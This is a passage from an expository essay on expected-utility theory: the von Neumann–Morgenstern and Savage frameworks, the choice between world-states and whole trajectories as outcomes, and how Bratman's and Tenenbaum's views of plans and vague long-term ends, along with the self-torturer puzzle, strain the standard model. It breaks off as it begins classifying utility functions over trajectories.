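# Expected-utility maximisation as a model of agency: single choices, whole trajectories and the ordinary idea of trying to achieve something

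## What does it mean to maximise expected utility?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices relate to its beliefs and preferences, especially when the agent is uncertain what its choices will lead to. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The orthodox theory, expected utility theory, can be summarised as "choose the option with the highest expected utility". Roughly, this is the option whose possible results are best on average, with each result weighted by its probability. Philosophers mostly treat this principle as a norm for rational choice. Economists have often used it to describe or predict what people actually do, and other writers use it to infer people's beliefs and desires from their choices.

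The theory grew out of attempts to value gambles. Writing to Pierre Fermat in 1654, Blaise Pascal proposed that a gamble is worth its average payout. Lara Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes a problem with this proposal. A gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on forever has an infinite average payout, since each term adds fifty cents, yet most people would pay only a modest sum to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli replied that extra money brings less satisfaction the more one already has. He proposed averaging the logarithm of a person's total wealth instead of the money itself, which makes the gamble worth $2 to somebody who owns nothing else. The quantity he substituted for money is utility. Bernoulli assumed that everyone had the same utility function. In the modern theory, each agent has its own, which may cover outcomes unrelated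 to money and which the theorist derives from the agent's preferences.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates most of the definitions. Someone going on a long walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella. There are three possible outcomes: she stays dry with her hands free (A), she stays dry but has to carry an umbrella (B), or she gets wet (C). She prefers A to B because carrying the umbrella is a nuisance, and B to C because getting wet is worse.

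An outcome is whatever the agent's preferences range over, and the modeller decides what that is. It could be a world-state, which is the state of the world at one time. For example, the walker is back at her front door at five o'clock with a dry coat and her umbrella under her arm. It could also be a trajectory, which is the whole sequence of world-states and actions. For example, she left at two, put the umbrella up on the ridge, lent it to a stranger for a mile, and got home at five. Many trajectories end in the same world-state. The textbook outcomes mix the two, since "dry" could describe the walker at her door, while "has an umbrella to carry" describes how the afternoon went.

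A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. If the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.4 chance of A and a 0.6 chance of C. Taking the umbrella gives B with probability 1, which also counts as a lottery. The prizes in a lottery may themselves be lotteries.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may face. The walker's policy might be to take the umbrella if the sky is grey at breakfast, turn back if rain starts within the first mile, and otherwise keep going. Together with a model of the weather, this policy gives a probability to every possible course of the afternoon, and so determines a lottery over trajectories.

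Finally, a preference relation compares lotteries two at a time. Decision theorists write L ≽ M when the agent finds L at least as good as M. Strict preference, L ≻ M, means that L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not. Indifference, L ∼ M, means that L ≽ M and M ≽ L both hold. If neither holds for some pair of lotteries, the ranking is incomplete.

### The formula, and why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

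Let u be a utility function, which attaches a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L that gives outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ).

Suppose the walker's utilities are 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she takes it. Now suppose a second walker has the same forecast and ranks the outcomes in the same order, but his utilities are 8, 4 and 2. For him, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so he leaves it at home.

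| | u(A): dry, hands free | u(B): dry, carrying umbrella | u(C): wet | EU of taking it | EU of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Second walker | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |

The two rank the outcomes the same way but disagree about what to do, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough to settle decisions under risk. Averages are not meaningful when numbers record only an order (an ordinal scale, like the one mineralogists use for hardness). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even chance of prizes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even chance of prizes numbered 0 and 5. But if only the order matters, the 5 can be relabelled as 10, which raises the second gamble's average to 5 and makes it the better one.

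A ranking does not show how far up B lies between C and A. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, saw that lotteries could be used to measure this. Suppose the first walker can choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is 1, because it is then simply A, and refuses it when p is 0, because it is then C. At some value of p in between, she does not mind which she gets. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 as the ends of the scale, the utility of B is that value of p.

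The value is 1/2 for the first walker, because 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5, and 1/3 for the second, because 1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 2 = 4. They disagree about the umbrella because leaving it at home gives a 0.4 chance of A. That is too low for the first walker, who needs at least 1/2 to give up B, but high enough for the second, who needs only 1/3.

The same procedure works for money, but the resulting utilities may not separate how much a person values money from how she feels about risk. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person who prefers £100 for certain to a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble pays £200 on average. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for her, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 and the sure £100 has a utility of 1, so her preference maximises expected utility. Economists routinely model such caution with a utility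 curve that flattens as the sums grow. Schwarz finds this strange. A person might value each extra pound equally and still dislike gambling, or value extra pounds less and less and still love to gamble.

### Four axioms and a theorem

All this assumes that the walkers weigh lotteries by averaging in the first place. The assumption follows from conditions on the preference relation alone, by a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern stated in 1944 and whose proof they published in 1947. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. In their now usual form the conditions are these:

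- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent prefers one of the two or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: for any L, M and N and any p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M. Some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.

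Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, which may be too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory casts doubt on whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, the agent satisfies completeness automatically, because it will end up choosing something. But if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, the agent may not have formed one, so completeness may fail.

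An apparent counterexample to continuity is that few people say they would accept any risk of death, however small, for $10. The encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the walk happens, and on tails the walker stays in with a book. If she prefers taking the umbrella when the walk is certain, then by independence she also prefers a plan to take it when the walk depends on the coin, because on tails she reads the book whichever plan she made. Critics of the theory have challenged this axiom more than the others, often citing a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 and that many people share.

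Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence condition. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), trace the first published versions to Jacob Marschak and John Nash, both in a single 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Herman Rubin had circulated the "if and only if" form the year before. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's mathematics was still sound, because they mixed classes of equally good lotteries instead of individual lotteries. Such mixtures make sense only if swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of the mixture, which is a form of independence. The confusion over the missing condition lasted until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952.

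The theorem is that a preference relation over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). A theorem of this kind, which derives a numerical description of preferences from axioms on them, is called a representation theorem.

The core of the proof repeats the elicitation procedure. Suppose the first walker sets out without an umbrella, but a friend with a spare one may join her, so that she faces a 0.4 chance of A, a 0.3 chance of B and a 0.3 chance of C. Continuity guarantees that some mixture of A and C is as good to her as B, and in her case it gives equal chances of each. By independence, replacing B with that mixture makes the lottery neither better nor worse for her. Half of B's 0.3 then goes to A and half to C, which leaves a 0.55 chance of A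 and a 0.45 chance of C. On the scale where A is 1 and C is 0, the expected utility of the original lottery is also 0.55 (0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0). Any lottery can be reduced in this way to a mixture of the best and worst outcomes, and independence also implies that the agent prefers the mixture with the larger chance of the best. Taking her own umbrella is worth only 0.5 to the walker, so this time she leaves it behind.

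Adding up A's chances in that argument treats a two-stage lottery as identical to a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Schwarz lists this as a fifth axiom, Reduction, while the encyclopedia treats it as a technical assumption. Either way, the theorem doesn't apply to an agent who cares whether a lottery has one stage or two, unless the modeller includes the stages in the description of the outcomes.

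The axioms determine u only up to a choice of zero and unit. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does any function a·u + b with a greater than 0, and no other function does. Mathematicians call u unique up to positive affine transformation. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but the ratio of one temperature difference to another is the same on both scales. The first walker's utilities of 10, 5 and 0 could equally be 1, 0.5 and 0, or 23, 13 and 3. They could not be the second walker's 8, 4 and 2, because B is halfway up the first walker's scale and a third of the way up the second's.

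It is meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another, because the zero point is arbitrary and moving it would change the ratio. Utilities also can't be compared between people. Two travellers may both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and both be indifferent between Bangkok and the same gamble on the other two, even though one would love a holiday in Cardiff and the other dislikes all three options. The theorem also doesn't establish whether anything inside the agent corresponds to u. Buchak separates theorists who think utility is psychologically real, such as strength of desire, from those who treat it as a convenient summary of preferences.

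### Savage: acts and states of nature

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given. A real walker has to judge the chance of rain from a grey sky and a forecast for the other side of the hill. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory for her situation, which derives both probabilities and utilities from her preferences.

Savage (1972, first published 1954) explains the set-up in *Foundations of Statistics* with the example of an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it.

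| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

The columns are states of nature, which are ways the uncertain facts could be. The cells are outcomes, which Savage called consequences. An act is a row of the table, or formally a function f that assigns an outcome f(s) to every state s. Two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one act. The expected utility of f is the sum, over all states, of P(s)·u(f(s)), where P(s) is the agent's probability for s.

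We can infer P from which bets the agent prefers. Suppose the walker can choose between £10 if it rains this afternoon and £10 if it stays dry. If she prefers the bet on rain, she thinks rain more likely, and Savage defined "more likely" by this kind of preference. Bets on an urn can then put a number on her probability of rain. If she thinks each of 100 balls is equally likely to be drawn, and is indifferent between a prize for rain and the same prize for drawing one of 60 marked balls, her probability of rain is 0.6.

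The method works only if her choice between the bets does not depend on the size of the prize, and if the prize is worth the same to her whichever state obtains. Savage has an axiom for each condition. The second condition restricts how outcomes can be described. "Having a bathing suit" does not qualify as an outcome, because the suit is worth more if the outing turns out to be to the beach, but "bringing a bathing suit to the beach" does. A further axiom, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of independence by letting an agent who is comparing two acts ignore any states in which their outcomes are the same. Savage derived a single probability function and a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation from preferences that satisfy all his axioms.

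The result is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts nobody could perform. One such act results in a miserable wet stroll whether it is rainy or sunny. Another, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, brings total bliss to everyone even in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

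Savage's "state" is easily confused with the world-states defined earlier. He defined it as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", but by "the world" he meant only the object about which the person is uncertain. That might be one egg, a dozen eggs (which have 4,096 possible states, since each egg may be good or rotten), or the entire past, present and future of the universe. A state of nature, in this sense, specifies how the uncertain matter turns out. It need not describe any particular moment, and the agent's act does not help bring it about. A world-state describes the world at one time, and the agent's act often does help bring it about. For example, "It rains this afternoon" is a state of nature, while "The walker is in her hall at five o'clock with wet hair" is a world-state, which counts as an outcome in Savage's scheme because it results from both the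 rain and her decision about the umbrella.

A state of nature is different from a trajectory, even when the state covers the whole history of the universe. A trajectory includes the agent's own actions, whereas the usual version of the theory assumes that no state rules out any act. A complete history, taken literally, would rule out every act except the one it records. Savage objected to the example of a universe-sized state mainly because it was vague, and he thought that small worlds, fitted to the problem at hand, often made things simpler.

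### What the formalism contains

Without its interpretation, the theory consists of a set of outcomes, a set of lotteries or acts built from those outcomes, and one relation that ranks the lotteries or acts two at a time.

The preference relation ranks lotteries without regard to what happened before the choice. A walker who promised to bring the umbrella for a friend faces the same two lotteries as one who promised nothing, unless the modeller counts breaking the promise as part of the outcome.

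The model also leaves out later choices, because it describes a single selection from a set of lotteries. If the walker can turn back after a mile, "leave the umbrella" is not a definite lottery, because its probabilities depend on what she would do if it started to rain. Savage dealt with this by including the later choices in the act. A fuller table would replace "break it into the bowl" with "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" and add a separate row for going out to breakfast in that case. A policy then counts as one decision, and Savage remarked that the theory "makes no formal reference to time".

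There is also no limit on what may count as an outcome. Savage allowed money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God. In Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on whether rational agents have to obey the axioms, a final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. The choice of outcomes can determine whether any utility function fits an agent's preferences. In an example that Schwarz takes from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. If the outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", no utility function fits her preferences, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which cannot exceed both of them. If the outcomes also include how the child got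 the treat, so that winning it in a fair toss differs from being given it outright, a utility function does fit. Her utilities then depend on the trajectory as well as on who ends up with the treat, which the axioms allow.

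## What do people ordinarily mean by "trying to achieve something"?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. In his book, Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue against cyclic preferences, such as preferring onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. In *Money Pump Arguments Assume Memoryless Agents*, an August 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, Dalcy objected that these arguments only work on agents that ignore their own past choices.

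One defence of acyclic preferences is that they are a useful tool. On this view, if our only notion of preference allowed cycles, we would have to invent one that didn't, because an acyclic notion is much more useful for describing systems that choose by predicting the effects of their choices. More loosely, these are systems "trying to achieve things in the world". This view leaves people free to describe other aspects of a system without a preference ordering.

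A reply in the same thread called this phrase too loose, saying that it really means picking the option with the highest expected value of the resulting world-state in a one-shot game. But in everyday speech, someone who cares about whole trajectories is also trying to achieve things, and money-pump arguments have much less interesting consequences for that person. The reply compared readers who learn the loose version to students on a first proofs course who see a dozen proofs by induction and no failures, and conclude that induction proves everything.

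The reply is right about everyday speech. Someone who wants to climb a mountain on foot is trying to achieve something, even though a helicopter could take them to the same summit. But the reply's translation is narrower than expected utility theory, which allows trajectories as outcomes. The modeller adds the restriction to final world-states.

### Seven assumptions

Moving from the everyday phrase to the formal model takes at least seven assumptions:

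- The agent has a preference relation. If we say that a woman is trying to learn Welsh, we credit her with an aim, and an aim is not yet a comparison between two things. This assumption asks for less on the as-if reading, where utilities only summarise choices.
- The relation ranges over the right things. The modeller has to decide whether she wants to be a Welsh speaker, which a world-state could record, or to have learnt the language by her own efforts, which takes a trajectory.
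- The relation is complete, so there are no two lotteries that she cannot compare.
- She deals with risk by averaging utilities. Two people can try equally hard to get rich while one gambles and the other saves, and nothing in the word "trying" implies that either of them satisfies independence.
- There is one choice. Another answer in Dalcy's thread complains that the axioms leave out sequences of choices altogether.
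- The ranking stays fixed. She doesn't come to want something else halfway through.
- Working out the best option costs nothing, in time or in effort.

### A chess player, a writer and a promise

Chess comes close to satisfying all seven. A game has three possible outcomes, and nearly every player ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. But "trying to win" does not determine a player's attitude to risk. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, a player who maximises her expected score is indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. If she is trying to win a tournament, she should take the draw when it is enough to win the tournament and gamble when only a win will do, however poor the odds.

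The position on the board doesn't always determine the result either. A player may claim a draw when the same position comes up for the third time, so two games can reach the same position but a draw can be claimed in only one of them. The modeller therefore has to include some of the game's history.

In principle, a chess player could make a single choice before the first move, by adopting a policy with a reply to every possible position. But nobody could write this policy out, so the assumption that computation takes no time or effort fails badly. If it were true, a player would see the best move at once. Real players have limited time, and much of their skill lies in deciding which lines are worth calculating. The assumption of a fixed ranking can hold even when a player changes aims. A player who stops playing for a win and starts playing for a draw still thinks winning is better, but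 now thinks it less likely.

Writing a book fits the model less well. It is a central example for the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, whose book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) is about actions that take time and aims that are not fully specified in advance. When a writer begins, she may not know how good or how long her book needs to be, or when it should be finished, and the answers she reaches in the third year may surprise her. In that case her ranking of possible books was neither complete nor fixed. In *Precis of Rational Powers in Action*, Tenenbaum (2023) asks whether a life of reading 3,182 novels and barely doing one's job is better than a life of reading 3,181 and doing the job slightly better, a question on which most of us have no view.

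The writer's goal also depends on more than the final world-state. If she pays a ghostwriter, there will be a finished book with her name on the cover, but she will not have written one. Her goal includes her own actions, so the outcomes have to be trajectories.

Suppose a man promises at noon to collect his sister from the station at six. If a neighbour drives her home first, she is still home by seven, but her brother has not kept his promise. He also would not break his promise to get two strangers to keep theirs. A utility function that counted the promises kept in the world would rank breaking his promise higher. A utility function over whole trajectories can avoid this by giving special weight to his own actions.

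The promise also makes sense only if there is more than one choice, because he makes it at noon to govern what he does at half past five. By then it is raining and he would rather stay in, but he goes. He prefers to go if his preferences are defined by his choices, but he acts against his preferences if they are closer to inclinations. People can say he is "trying to keep his promise" without deciding between these descriptions, but the modeller has to decide. Decision-tree separability assumes that only what can still be reached matters. Under that assumption, the promise matters at half past five only if breaking it makes the outcome worse.

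### Intentions and plans

The writer and the brother both have intentions about the future, and the formal model does not represent these separately. In work going back to 1987, the philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as a state of mind that cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires.

Suppose a driver can take either of two equally good roads and settles on the eastern one. She may still be indifferent between them, but it now makes sense for her to look up petrol stations on the eastern road and stop thinking about the other. Her preferences alone would not explain this, because they were the same before she settled.

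On Bratman's account, plans are usually partial. Suppose someone decides in March to spend August in Italy, and leaves the trains and hotels for later. She then has to work out how to get there, and she rules out options that conflict with the plan, such as a job starting in August. The plan is also somewhat stable, so she doesn't reconsider it whenever a friend mentions Greece. Planning this way helps people with limited time and attention, and it lets others rely on them. A defender of expected utility theory could accept most of this account as good advice for people who cannot calculate everything.

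The harder question is whether having made a plan can give someone a reason to follow it when she would now prefer to do something else. On a time-slice view, what it is rational for her to do now depends only on her present attitudes. Tenenbaum places Bratman with David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and others who think it can also depend on earlier actions and attitudes.

### Ends that are vague and take time

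Tenenbaum's own theory departs further from standard decision theory, which he describes as moving from one momentary attitude (a preference) to another (a choice). His theory starts and ends with actions in progress. For example, I am making a cake, so I am making the batter. The theory's main principle is that a rational agent pursues sufficient means to her ends, and he argues that this implies she does not pursue incompatible ends.

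He calls baking a cake a "gappy" action. The baker turns on the oven, whips the eggs, listens to the radio for a minute and then measures the flour. Listening to the radio is not a means to making the cake, but she can't listen for too long or the whipped eggs will turn to mush. If a friend rings to ask for help moving house, she says no, because she is baking.

She has not decided exactly how good the cake must be or how late it can be ready, so there is plausibly no exact millisecond at which she has to stop listening. At every moment she may prefer to listen for one more millisecond, since this will make no difference to the cake. But if she always acts on that preference, she will never bake it. The same problem arises when someone reads one more tweet before going back to work.

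Tenenbaum concludes that a theory of rationality for vague long-term ends has to permit an agent to pass up the option she most prefers at the moment for the sake of such an end. It also has to require her to do this often enough. It cannot specify exactly when, because any particular moment would be arbitrary.

This has the odd consequence that whether someone is rational over a period is not determined by whether she is rational at each moment in it. He calls this the nonsupervenience thesis. For example, a novelist can rationally take today off, and tomorrow, and the day after. If she does this all year, she may have acted rationally every day and still have acted irrationally over the year.

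The theory also supports satisficing, which means aiming for "enough" instead of the most. Tenenbaum thinks the baker has nothing to maximise, since no combination of cake and radio is the best one, whereas the usual defence of satisficing is that people are not clever enough to maximise. He has a similar complaint about the assumption that computation takes no time or effort. On a subway ride to work, he could have marked a paper, read a book, played a game on his phone or looked for a slightly better seat, but he daydreamed instead. He fell short of the decision-theoretic ideal if any of these had higher utility, but he thinks nothing was wrong, because he was going to work and the train was taking him there.

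People manage long projects with intermediate policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week. A strict policy, such as never leaving the house on Wednesdays between nine and seven, makes it easier to avoid drifting, but the writer has to turn down whatever comes up during those hours. These policies look a lot like Bratman's plans, but Tenenbaum thinks intentions about the future need no special rules, because the requirements on them follow from the requirement to pursue means to one's ends.

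That may go too far. Suppose a woman intends to move to Japan in two years, knows that she has to apply for a permit this week, and does nothing. She already seems irrational, although it is hard to name anything she is doing that counts as moving to Japan. Bratman can criticise her intention directly, but Tenenbaum has to find an action already under way before he can criticise her.

Tenenbaum does accept that an agent needs more than the right principles. In one of his examples, two cowards set out for the Holy Grail and learn that a frightening rabbit guards the path. One keeps the aim but spends the rest of her life taking a few steps forward and running back. The other decides she never wanted the trinket and goes home. The second coward never fails to pursue the means to her ends, because she gives up each end as soon as it becomes dangerous. She also makes no mistake under a model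 that evaluates each choice by her current ranking. But Tenenbaum thinks she is still not ideally rational, because her cowardice limits which ends she can pursue.

### Where preferences and risk come in

Tenenbaum thinks that people's preferences come from their ends and often cover only a small range of options. Someone building a house has a reason to choose bricks over straw, because the end itself makes some houses better than others. If one hike is better than another in every respect that the hiker cares about, she prefers it. A parent who leaves a football match to comfort a child may have a further end of putting the child first. Such preferences don't guarantee a ranking of every possible life. But amounts of wealth, which is useful for almost any end, can be ranked fairly precisely, and Tenenbaum thinks that decision theory is most convincing in areas like this.

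His treatment of risk depends on a distinction between doing something and trying to do it. During the pandemic, he began arranging to travel from Toronto to Rio de Janeiro, then realised he did not know whether the trip was possible. In his view, he could then no longer be engaged in travelling to Rio, but he could still try to travel there, which is a different end with its own standards. For example, someone who moves his right foot to the side a couple of times is arguably not even trying to dance the tango, while someone who carefully follows the instructions is making a better attempt. Other things being equal, a person who is trying to do something will choose the method more likely to work.

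This is much weaker than maximising expected utility, because it doesn't specify how to weigh a small chance of a fortune against a good chance of a modest sum. Tenenbaum leaves that to the agent, who can settle it by averaging utilities or by one of the more permissive rules that Buchak and others have proposed. He uses the same distinction to explain the choices that Allais described, where people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble but don't show the same caution when every option is risky. Tenenbaum thinks certainty differs from a high probability in more than degree, because a person who is certain of a million knows that she will make it and is no longer merely trying to.

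### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) introduced a more precise problem related to the one about the cake and the radio. A man wears a device that gives him electric shocks, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. He can turn the dial up one setting at a time but never down. He receives $10,000 for each advance, according to the figures in White (2017).

Let Xₙ be the outcome in which the man stops at setting n and keeps n × $10,000. His preferences go as follows:

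1. He cannot feel the difference between any two adjacent settings, and he would like the money. So X₁ ≻ X₀, X₂ ≻ X₁, and so on up to X₁₀₀₀ ≻ X₉₉₉.
2. He can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. At 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10,000,000 to have the device turned off. So X₀ ≻ X₁₀₀₀.
3. By transitivity, the preferences in step 1 imply that X₁₀₀₀ ≻ X₀, which contradicts step 2.

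No utility function fits these preferences, because they would require u(X₀) < u(X₁) < … < u(X₁₀₀₀) < u(X₀).

*The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Chrisoula Andreou, explains why the standard theory gives him so little help in deciding what to do. At any setting n below 1,000, he could still decide to stop at n + 1 instead, and he prefers to do so. So, under the theory, he should not stop at n. This rules out every stopping point except 1,000, which he likes less than never having started. Weakness of will isn't the problem, since Quinn stipulates that the man could stop if he decided to.

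Quinn's solution is for the man to be resolute. He should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance, say setting 50, where he will have $500,000, and stop there. When he reaches 50, he will prefer to go on to 51, but he knew this when he made the plan and has learnt nothing new since. Quinn's principle is that a reasonable strategy still binds an agent who correctly foresaw the later facts, including his own preferences.

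This explains why he should stick to a plan to stop at 50, but not why he should choose that plan. When he is planning, he prefers a plan to stop at 51, and would prefer 52 to that. Any plan he makes can be at most reasonable, never the best available. So Quinn has to give up maximisation both when the man makes the plan and when he carries it out.

Another response is to accept that he may go all the way to 1,000. Duncan MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, argues that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose from them. If these really are the man's preferences, then wherever he stops short of 1,000, he passes up something he likes better. This view is consistent, but it does not explain what is wrong with ending up in agony when he could have had half a million dollars and a slight tingle. MacIntosh was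 answering Andreou, who uses the self-torturer as a model of procrastination. The procrastinator prefers each small indulgence to getting on with the work, cannot say exactly where it would be best to stop, and regrets the result.

Andreou's own solution is based on the fact that people judge options as poor, good or great, as well as preferring some to others. The self-torturer might judge a low setting with some money as good and setting 1,000 as terrible, even though he prefers the higher setting in every adjacent pair. Andreou thinks that instrumental rationality also requires him not to end up in an unnecessarily low category. He can then stop at any of a range of good settings, without having to find one that is better than its neighbours. The categories have vague borders, so this doesn't give him an exact place to stop, but it explains why going to 1,000 is a mistake.

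### Can a ranking of trajectories replace all this?

Decision theorists' general reply to cases about plans and projects is to rank whole trajectories. A comment in another LessWrong discussion, *A Confusion about Preference Orderings*, applies this to an agent that appears to go round in circles. It proposes ranking courses of events, such as staying in one state indefinitely or spending a while in one state and then moving to another, rather than the states the agent passes through. A later comment in Dalcy's thread makes the similar point that someone who enjoys moving round a cycle prefers the movement itself, not any of the states along the way.

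This works well for the brother, whose utility function can give a lower value to trajectories in which he breaks his promise. A utility function can also represent a plan, by giving a lower value to trajectories in which the agent abandons the plan without having learnt anything new.

Vague projects are harder, but a simple model goes a long way. Suppose a writer has 300 days. Each day off is worth 1 to her, and k days of work produce a book worth 4k − k²/100. The book gets better more and more slowly until day 200, after which further revision makes it worse. The value of the whole trajectory is

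u = 4k − k²/100 + (300 − k).

This is highest when k = 150, where it equals 525. Any 150 of the 300 days will do, so no particular day is decisive. The exact number hardly matters either, since 149 days of work give 524.99. But if she takes every day off, she gets only 300. So in the model, one more day off is trivial, but taking all 300 off is a disaster. The model doesn't need permissions to act against one's preferences, because the writer's preferences are about the whole period.

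However, the model gives an exact best number, and Tenenbaum denies that there is one. The same disagreement arises over the self-torturer. "Go up to setting n and stop" is already a trajectory, so the man's preferences are cyclic even when they range over trajectories. To give him a utility function, the decision theorist has to change his preferences so that at least one step up is not worth taking. There is some reason to change them. If the pain of the whole climb is at least as bad for him as losing $10,000,000, then the pain of the average step is at least as bad as losing $10,000, assuming that we can add up the pain in this way. For at least one step, the added pain must then be bad enough to cancel out the payment, whether or not he can feel it.

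Tenenbaum finds this extremely implausible. In his version of the puzzle, each step pays $100,000. Suppose sₙ is the last setting at which the self-torturer may rationally stop, and someone who has never seen the device already has as much pain as sₙ from a bad back. A company offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will raise her pain to the level of sₙ₊₁. She cannot feel the difference, and she would like a new kitchen. Surely she may rationally accept. But if moving from sₙ to sₙ₊₁ for $100,000 is a bad bargain for the self-torturer, it seems to be a bad bargain for her too. Tenenbaum's explanation is that a long series of such choices threatens the goal of living a relatively pain-free life, whereas a single offer does not.

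A decision theorist who ranks trajectories can treat the two cases differently because they have different histories. Turning the dial past a planned stopping point may be worse than accepting a single offer from a cosmetics company, even if the pain and the money are the same. That accounts for the woman with the bad back. But the dial still has a last acceptable setting, because any complete and transitive ranking of 1,001 stopping points has a best one or several tied for best. Tenenbaum adds that the puzzle doesn't depend on vague thresholds, since repeated gambles can produce a very similar structure.

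Another of his arguments concerns how much detail a ranking needs. Mary prefers apples to pears, but not if the apple is rotten. We could say that she prefers fresh apples to pears, but she might still choose a perfect pear over a dry, fresh apple. Tenenbaum thinks that there will be exceptions like this however we specify the options. How she gets the apple also matters. If she climbs an electric fence and predictably loses her sense of taste, she has acted irrationally, even if she chose the right fruit. A complete trajectory would include the fence and everything else, so it would leave no room for exceptions. But Mary has never considered anything described in that much detail. A theorist would have to construct a ranking of complete trajectories from her aims, which may be too vague to determine one.

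The decision theorist might say that she ought to have such a ranking anyway. Tenenbaum replies with the Toleration Constraint, that a theory of instrumental rationality should not prescribe what people care about. Under decision theory, somebody can rationally prefer the destruction of the university to scratching her finger. It would be strange if she could not also rationally want to write a good book without having decided exactly how good. Some versions of decision theory relax completeness to allow gaps or imprecision in preferences, but Tenenbaum thinks they are still wrong to start from comparisons instead of from what the person is doing.

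The decision theorist can still use the writer's curve as an approximation, since it gives roughly the amount of work a sensible writer would do. But the figure of 150 days then comes from the modeller's choice of curve, and a writer who stops after 140 days, or who has no curve, has not made a mistake.

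## What changes when preferences range over trajectories?

The utility function for the writer with 300 days depended on how she spent the whole period, whereas most textbook utility functions depend only on how things end. We can compare the two kinds by defining both on trajectories. Write a trajectory of n steps as

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, sₙ),

where sₜ is the world-state at time t and aₜ is the action that the agent takes at that time.

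### From a policy to a lottery

An agent can rarely choose a trajectory directly. Its policy and the environment together determine a lottery over trajectories, as the walker's policy and the weather did. A policy may also choose actions at random, so the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the states that follow them.

Suppose an agent starts at position 0 on a line and takes n steps, each to the left (L) or to the right (R). If n is 2, the four possible sequences, LL, LR, RL and RR, end at positions −2, 0, 0 and 2. An agent that chooses each step by tossing a fair coin has a 1/4 chance of each sequence. An agent that tosses the coin only for its first step and then steps back to 0 has a 1/2 chance of LR and a 1/2 chance of RL.

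Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to such lotteries without new assumptions. The theorem places no restriction on the utility function u, so LR and RL could differ in value as much as any two prizes, even though both consist of one step each way.

### Three classes of utility function

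An end-state utility depends only on the final world-state:

u(τ) = U(sₙ).

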